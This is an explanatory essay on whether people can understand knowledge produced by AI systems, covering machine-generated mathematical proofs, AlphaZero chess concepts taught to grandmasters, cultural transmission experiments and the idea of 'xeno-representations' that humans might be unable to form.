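Long proofs can still be understandable. Looking at each machine in the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value for one second would take nearly six years. But the people who wrote the proof know how their programs recognise machines that run forever, so they understand the method without looking at every machine.

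A checker may not need a complete proof. Suppose two pens look identical to a colour-blind man, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. They repeat this twenty times, and each time she correctly says whether he swapped them. The chance of doing this by guessing is less than one in a million, so he now has excellent evidence that the pens differ, but no better idea of what red looks like.

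In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved a much more general result of this kind. A checker with limited time can verify any answer that a computer could find with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding it took exponential time. The checker does this by asking random questions of a helper with far more computing power, and it doesn't have to trust the helper. So a superintelligence could convince us of many facts that we couldn't work out ourselves, without our understanding why they were true.

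### Proofs by machines

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which mathematicians had to judge an AI's work. In one, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs, among a given number of points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument, and nine of them, including Timothy Gowers, published remarks on it. People had failed to find the argument for decades, but experts could follow it once they saw it.

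The other case is the Navier–Stokes problem. About ten thousand AI agents exchanged millions of messages to produce OpenAI's proposed solution, and the company released a version in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently settled" but is still doing its own evaluation.

When Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to check that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. People may understand the proof only much later, if at all, as the Claude model's unread proof about permanents shows. The OpenAI paper that baffled a senior mathematician may only have needed clearer writing, since people write baffling papers too. None of these cases shows that a proof is beyond human understanding, because mathematicians have had only weeks or months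 to study the proofs.

### Teaching chess to world champions

The most direct test so far used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

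To find these concepts, they started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something there late in its training. AlphaZero considers many ways that a game might continue and chooses one. At each move *t*, the activity inside its network is a long list of numbers. Call this list *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> for the continuation that AlphaZero chose and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

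*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every move. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. They kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. A list of weights that passes this test represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. They also searched for things that a plan avoids, by reversing the inequality.

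Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. With useful concepts, it improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
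- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from games between human grandmasters.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this figure to their rule for choosing a student that hadn't already learned the concept, so it doesn't mean that all the removed candidates were unteachable. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest.

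In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and the knight and bishop at six together. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

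Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles for each concept before the lesson and four different ones after it. The lesson consisted of AlphaZero's solutions to the earlier puzzles, with no names or descriptions for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
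| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since only four people took part. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. By the usual formula, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. If it were exactly 0.32, chance would produce a change this large about one time in fifty, and if it were larger, chance would do so more often.

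The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the champions may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway.

If the gain is real, it is evidence against the claim that AlphaZero beats people only by using concepts they can't learn. The researchers suspect that people form habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely. The difference would then be in experience rather than in what each mind is able to think. But the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn, so the result is little evidence of whether people could learn the ones they discarded.

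### Learning what people rarely discover

Brinkmann and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,155 people and a simpler task. Players made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because this led to the links worth 400. Each population had five generations of eight players. Everyone after the first generation could pick a player from the previous generation, see that player's moves and copy them.

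In fifteen populations, all the players were human. Only one of these 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the other fifteen, three of the first eight players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. People learned the strategy from the programs in all fifteen, and it survived to the last generation in nine. About 30% to 50% of the players in the later generations also mentioned the strategy when they described their approach in writing, so they were doing more than copying moves.

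The strategy's spread shows that a discovery can be very rare among people for reasons unrelated to their ability to understand it. It doesn't show that machine discoveries are usually easy to learn, because the researchers designed this strategy to be hard to discover but easy to learn.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Go players have also improved since AlphaGo beat the best of them, and that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English. But a fluent explanation may still teach people poorly. Ai and colleagues taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing tests that rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. They then tested the learners on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists.

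Some participants read explanations written by language models. Other language models rated these explanations more highly than the experts' templates from earlier studies, but the participants who read them did no better than people who studied alone. Short explanations by experts helped, but only people who had done relatively well to begin with. These results are exploratory, but the strategy was the same in every group. If researchers had tried only the language models' explanations, they might have wrongly concluded that these people couldn't learn the strategy from a lesson.

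### Concepts that people may be unable to form

Pierucci and colleagues separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of from concepts that they couldn't represent at all. The strategy in Brinkmann's experiment is the first kind, and the chess concepts probably are too. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that language models may also contain "xeno-representations", distinctions that a model uses but that people have no adequate concept for.

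Their mathematical argument applies Cantor's theorem to a network's internal states. If there were infinitely many states, finite descriptions couldn't cover every way of dividing them into two groups. They accept that a real network has only finitely many states, so every division has some description, though perhaps a very long one. A toy network of ten on-off units has 1,024 states, and the number of ways to divide them has 309 digits. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and a trained model may use none of them. The same argument applies to human brains, but it doesn't show that one person has concepts another could never learn.

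They also describe how researchers could look for real cases. A candidate would be a recurring pattern of activity in a model that changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, but that nobody can interpret. For example, one pattern might respond to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" would roughly describe what these have in common, but the model might be using a more precise distinction. This example is hypothetical, like all the others in the paper, so the paper contains no evidence of a concept that people can't form.

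Pierucci and colleagues also suggest why nobody has found a real xeno-representation. Researchers usually choose a human idea, such as refusal or deception, and look for it inside a model, so they mostly find human ideas. But even a pattern that met all the criteria for a xeno-representation might only be one that nobody understood yet. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts darken photographic plates in the dark. He could repeat the effect but had no adequate concept for it, and physicists developed one over the following decades. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people may eventually understand some xeno-representations.

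Yampolskiy argues more directly that people couldn't understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He imagines an AI that weighs a hundred facts about someone who wants a mortgage. It could explain its decision by giving the two most important facts, which would be easy to follow but inaccurate, or by listing every fact and its weight, which would be accurate but unhelpful. He adds that some data can't be described in less space than the data themselves take up, so some decisions may have no explanation that is both short and exact.

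This shows that an exact explanation can be too long for people, but understanding rarely requires so much detail. Physicists can explain why air pushes on the inside of a tyre without following each molecule. If a decision depended on a hundred unrelated details, a greater mind could remember them all, but it wouldn't know any deeper reason that we had missed.

Yampolskiy also compares us to a small child who asks where babies come from and is told about a stork. The child will understand the real answer in a few years, so the comparison doesn't show a permanent limit. He also predicts that people won't be able to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and no one can measure the IQ that a concept requires.

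### How to recognise a true barrier

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test in which a model teaches someone one of its concepts through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts whether the concept applies to new cases. If it were a chess concept, they would have to recognise it in positions they had never seen. If people kept failing, the lesson might be too long, the explanation might be poor, or the concept might be beyond their understanding.

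If people can't follow an idea because it is too long, they should be able to follow shorter versions of it, and the time they need should rise with the length. Notes and teamwork should also help. Mathematicians already work with very long proofs. The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people have ever known all of it.

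If the explanation is poor, a different teacher or different examples should work better. So before blaming the learners, researchers would have to try many kinds of lesson, including some taught by people who had partly grasped the idea.

The best evidence for a true barrier would be a concept with a short explanation that people still couldn't learn. To show that the lessons were sufficient, an AI student with no more speed or working memory than a person would need to learn the concept from the same lessons. People would need to do no better than chance on new cases, even after years of varied teaching. The chess researchers used AI students but didn't limit their speed and memory to human levels, and their human students had only a short course.

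Even a result like this wouldn't prove that a concept is closed to human minds, because the next lesson might work. If one person learns the concept and can apply it to new cases, it isn't closed. Repeated failure can only make closure more likely, just as a long run doesn't prove that a program will never stop.
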